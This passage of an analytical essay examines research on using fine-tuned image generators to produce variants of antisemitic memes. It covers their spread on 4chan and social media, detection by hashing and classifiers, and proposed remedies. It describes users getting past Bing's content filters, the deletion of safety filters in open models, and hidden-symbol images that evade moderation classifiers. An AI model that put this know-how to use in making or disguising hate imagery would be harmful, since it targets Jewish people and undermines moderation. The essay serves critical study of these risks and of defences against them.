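The failure rate looks like a bigger obstacle, since only 24% of the inspected DreamBooth images were successful. For someone who can throw the failures away, this means one success in about four images (1/0.24 ≈ 4.2). At five seconds per picture, a person could pick out 100 successful variants in about 35 minutes. If every image succeeded or failed independently of the others, the chance of at least one success among eight would be:

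1 − (1 − 0.24)⁸ ≈ 0.89

Given the margin of error around the 24%, the share of such batches with at least one success could be anywhere from 77% to 96%. Even SDEdit, with a 10% success rate, would produce at least one success in 57% of them.

The images are probably not independent, however, because all eight in a batch come from the same description. Half of the descriptions belonged to the other meme. If none of those worked and the other half worked 48% of the time, the overall rate would still be 24%, but only about 50% of the batches would contain a success, and generating more images from the same descriptions could not raise that figure. In the most extreme case, each description always works or never does, and the chance of a success stays at 24% however many images are generated. The published figures don't show where the true chance lies between 24% and 89%. A user whose description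 fails can write another, but that again requires human work.

Nobody timed how long it takes to make these variants by hand, either. A skilled Photoshop user can add a sombrero to an existing Merchant image without redrawing the rest, and will rarely need four attempts. The model's advantage should be largest for people without that skill and for anyone who wants to attack many targets at once.

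A shortage of variants was probably not stopping anyone from spreading hateful memes either. The earlier 4chan study reported about 3,300 variants on a single board, including false positives, and copying one takes little effort. A generator is more useful for targeting someone who does not yet appear in a variant, such as a local politician or a private person, but the experiment did not test such targets.

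### What people did with image generators

Qu's team posted none of their pictures, so the experiment measured the production of variants but not their spread. Spread depends on who shares a picture, whom a platform shows it to and how soon a moderator removes it. As evidence that AI-made memes do spread, the team cited AI-generated Pepes on Reddit and Know Your Meme, and "Balenciaga Pope", a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket that went viral in March 2023. The Pope picture shows that an AI image can spread quickly, but it wasn't a variant of a hateful meme, so it is weak evidence of how widely a Happy Merchant variant would spread.

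Better evidence arrived in October 2023, five months after the paper's release, when 4chan users organised a campaign to make racist images and post them elsewhere. 404 Media's *4chan Uses Bing to Flood the Internet With Racist Images* describes an illustrated guide, linked by one user in a thread, with instructions to generate pictures, add captions and post them on Telegram, Twitter and Instagram. The campaign's main tool was Bing Image Creator, a free Microsoft service that had just switched to OpenAI's DALL·E 3. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* reports that 254 posts on /pol/ had mentioned the tool's web address since 1 October. That is a tiny share of the board's traffic, which averaged about 100,000 posts a day in the archive that Qu and colleagues used for their prompts (134 million posts over three and a half years). However, the 254 posts are only mentions of the address and don't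 show how many images users made.

Qu and colleagues were right that people would use image generators for hate campaigns, but these users had an easier method than the one in the experiment. Instead of fine-tuning a model, they typed descriptions into a website run by Microsoft, which had filters in place and told Bellingcat it was adding more. One of the guide's model examples was a crying Pepe being forced to take a vaccine at gunpoint, which suggests that DALL·E 3 could place the frog in a new scene without users training it on him. The experiment assumed an attacker who controls every parameter of the model, which this campaign didn't need.

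People chose the pictures and posted them by hand, without automation. ADL's *Propaganda for Fun* names speed, scale and skill as the three things that set AI propaganda apart. This resembles the argument in "Unsafe Diffusion", but by scale ADL means crowdsourcing, in which many people around the world each contribute a few images and one thread collects dozens.

Some users then began to hide the Happy Merchant inside harmless-looking scenes, so that a viewer notices him only from a distance or when the picture is small. In *For the Lulz?*, Cauberghs (2023) found such images on 4chan, along with posts encouraging others to make them. ADL found them on Gab, Telegram and X, including two in which a crowd of migrants forms the figure. These pictures are closer to the 2023 experiment because their makers have to give the model the meme as an image. In April 2024, a white supremacist group rented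 a billboard near Detroit to display what appears to be an AI-made image of a mountain range with Hitler's face in it. ADL and Cauberghs collected examples but did not estimate how common such images were.

Gaba and De Cristofaro (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI in Anonymous Spaces*, made a small count. They gathered about 900 images from April to July 2024 and used an automatic detector to pick out the AI-made ones, which left 66 after further sorting. Of these, 19 (28.8%) were antisemitic. The set included Happy Merchant caricatures and several Pepes, some of them harmless, such as a frog in knight's armour. More than 800 of the 900 images came from a Twitter account known for reposting 4chan material, and the rest from threads devoted to "memetic warfare". The 28.8% therefore describes what one account and one group of enthusiasts chose to post, and can't be read as a rate for 4chan,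 let alone for AI images in general.

### Thirty million views

The largest figures come from CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism on social media. In *AI-Generated Antisemitism* (2026), its analysts confirmed 307 AI-generated antisemitic posts from January 2025 to February 2026. The posts had 30.3 million views in total, and platforms had removed 63.5% of them. TikTok, Instagram and YouTube accounted for 79.2% of the posts.

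Most of this material differs from what Qu and colleagues had in mind. Much of it is video or sound, and one AI-generated song that celebrates attacks on Tel Aviv makes up a significant share of the set. One of the examples CyberWell describes in detail does feature the Happy Merchant. This video on X, made with the tool Grok Imagine, animates the caricature to accompany a cryptocurrency joke. A single Instagram user, who made fake news broadcasts, produced 5.5% of the posts (about 17) and drew 18.6% of all views (about 5.6 million). That audience seems to come more from one account's popularity than from mass production.

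CyberWell searched with keywords and detection software, and its analysts kept the posts they judged antisemitic and AI-made. This can establish that at least 307 such posts existed, but not what share of all posts they were, because nobody counted the rest. By contrast, *Synthetic Politics* (2025) ran a detector over posts on X about the 2024 US election and classed about 12% of the images as AI-generated. CyberWell also infers a sharp rise, because it dates 98.4% of the posts to June 2025 or later. A rise is plausible given the new video tools of that year, but it is uncertain because June is also when the group discovered the song and began to flag it for removal.

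View counts also can't show how much AI added, because that depends on what the same people would have posted without it. Some would have made nothing, but others would have shared an old drawing and perhaps reached just as many viewers.

CyberWell is a "trusted flagger" for Meta, TikTok and YouTube, which means it reports posts to them through a special channel. Some of the removals may have followed its own reports, in which case the removal rate for posts it never saw would be lower. CyberWell also says that many of the removed posts had already drawn large audiences.

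JNS's *Report exposes network of fake AI rabbis promoting antisemitism on TikTok* describes something closer to organised spread, with 49 accounts and more than 950,000 followers. But those accounts used invented people rather than memes.

For still images, the best recent evidence is again about production. Chu and colleagues asked current models for hateful scenes with animals or toy characters in place of people. They received a picture for 92.1% of the requests and a hateful one for 88.3%. Of the eight models they tested with text prompts, only OpenAI's GPT Image 2 often failed to return a picture, about a third of the time. In *Re-generating hate*, Crichton and Torres (2026) converted far-right images from Telegram and X into prompts and had commercial models redraw them. The models often dropped the most explicit markers but kept the underlying bias. A Happy Merchant without his nose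 and posture would no longer be that meme, though the picture could still be antisemitic. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) extends the concern to stories told across several pictures.

### Why new variants are hard to catch

Platforms commonly look for known hateful images by reducing each upload to a short fingerprint, or hash, and comparing it with a list of hashes from banned pictures. A perceptual hash describes the broad pattern of light and dark, so it barely changes when someone resizes or recompresses the file. A common version has 64 bits, and the distance between two pictures is the number of bits that differ. Gaba and De Cristofaro, who used this method to find images that appeared in both of their sources, treated two pictures as the same if the distance was below five.

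Matching software can catch a copy of a known Merchant, but it usually misses the first copy of a variant with a different hat, background and pose, whether a person or a model made it. Once a moderator has banned that variant, the software can catch later copies. A generator increases the number of first copies. If someone posts 100 different variants once each, the software has nothing to match, which is why Cauberghs expects mass variation to overwhelm human moderators.

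In principle, a classifier doesn't have this weakness, because it works from what a picture shows. Qu and colleagues had trained one for the first half of their paper, and it correctly classified 90% of the images in their general test. But it flagged only 19 of the 43 successful meme variants (44.19%). They concluded that hateful memes need special attention.

The gap is smaller than it looks because accuracy also counts safe images that are correctly passed. Of the team's 800 labelled images, 580 were safe, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have scored about 73%. It is fairer to compare the 44% with recall, the share of unsafe images that a classifier catches, which was 78% in the general test. With only 43 images, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 59%, which is still clearly below 78%.

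The classifier flagged 19 of the 43 successful variants, probably in part because it had few hateful examples to learn from. Only 35 of the 800 labelled images were hateful, and about 21 of those would have been used for training. Another likely reason is that 16 of the 43 variants were Pepes, which may not have been hateful. The paper doesn't break down the flagged images by meme, but if all 19 were Merchants, the classifier caught 19 of the 27 Merchants, or 70%.

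Later tests found weak detection of hate in other classifiers too. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, compared eight of them, including the one from 2023, on about 10,000 images. They used the F1 score, which combines recall *R* with precision *P*, the share of flagged images that really are unsafe:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The average was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hateful ones. Some classifiers trained only on real-world images also did worse on AI-generated images.

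The hidden images are even harder to detect. For *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) made 1,571 pictures that conceal a slur or a hate symbol, such as the Happy Merchant. The best of six moderation classifiers caught 20.9% of the hidden slurs and 24.5% of the hidden symbols, and none of nine general models that can read images caught more than 10.2% of either. Blurring the pictures and then increasing the contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate from 3% to 70%. These rates cover only hateful pictures, so they don't show how many innocent pictures the model would flag after the same processing.

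A less prominent comparison test from that study matters more for ordinary variants. The researchers also showed the classifiers 39 pictures of undisguised hate symbols, and the commercial moderation services missed most of them. Microsoft's two services flagged 13% and 44%, Google's flagged 15% and OpenAI's flagged 3%. The general models did far better, and GPT-4o recognised all 39.

By 2026 the best general models were useful for detecting hateful images but still missed many. GPT-5.5 detected 73.9% of the hateful animal pictures in Chu and colleagues' collection. Specialised methods did much better. In one, a model describes the scene, rewrites the description with people in place of the animals, and then classifies the text. This method detected 92.7% of the hateful pictures in the test and wrongly flagged 3 of 3,650 harmless ones. A small model that the team fine-tuned for the task detected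 97.2%. However, the harmless pictures mostly showed everyday scenes, whereas a real moderator's difficult cases include distinguishing a Pepe that mocks a politician from one that attacks the politician's religion.

### Remedies, and a user who controls the model

Qu and colleagues proposed four ways to prevent such images: cleaner training data, prompt filters, output classifiers, and editing tools that block hateful subjects. All four are easier to apply on a company's servers than on a user's own computer.

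Cleaner training data would do little against DreamBooth or SDEdit, since the user supplies the meme. The evidence that cleaning helps in general is also weak. DALL·E mini had the smallest estimated share of hateful training images of the four models, 0.06%, yet it generated the most hateful pictures. Four models with different designs are too few to settle whether a somewhat cleaner dataset makes a model safer, but these results don't support the idea.

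**Prompt filters** cut the share of unsafe images by about a third, from 14.56% to 9.34%, when the team discarded every prompt that contained one of 66 keywords. The test favoured the filter because the researchers had used the same keywords to find many of the prompts. On hosted services, the October 2023 campaign got past Microsoft's filters, and ADL's *New AI Video Generators Produce Antisemitic and Hateful Content* (2025) reported that four video tools had complied with at least 40% of 50 hateful prompts. Filters on a hosted service still slow people down, and the company can improve them or close an account, but users of an open model can delete the filters.

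The same applies to output classifiers. Qu and colleagues switched off Stable Diffusion's built-in safety filter to study what the model would produce, and a better classifier would be just as easy to remove.

**Editing tools that refuse hateful subjects** are the only proposal aimed directly at the meme experiment. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service could check each customer's pictures before training on them. Matching the pictures against known hateful memes would work well here because the customer has to upload the original meme. But the methods behind DreamBooth and Textual Inversion are public, and a user with the model's parameters can run a version of the code without the check. A more ambitious approach would be to alter the model before release so that later training on hateful subjects fails. This protection would have to withstand a determined user who can change every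 parameter, without impairing the harmless fine-tuning that makes open models popular. It would also come too late for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which people have been downloading since 2022.

Platforms can still remove images made with open models, and a moderator who recognises a Happy Merchant doesn't need to know whether a machine drew it. Removal rates differ widely between platforms. In CyberWell's set, TikTok had removed 88.2% of the posts, Meta 67%, YouTube 28.1% and X 20%. These figures don't give a reliable ranking, because the mix of posts also differed and platforms removed violent ones more often. But the wide gap between TikTok and X probably reflects policy and effort as well as the difficulty of detection.
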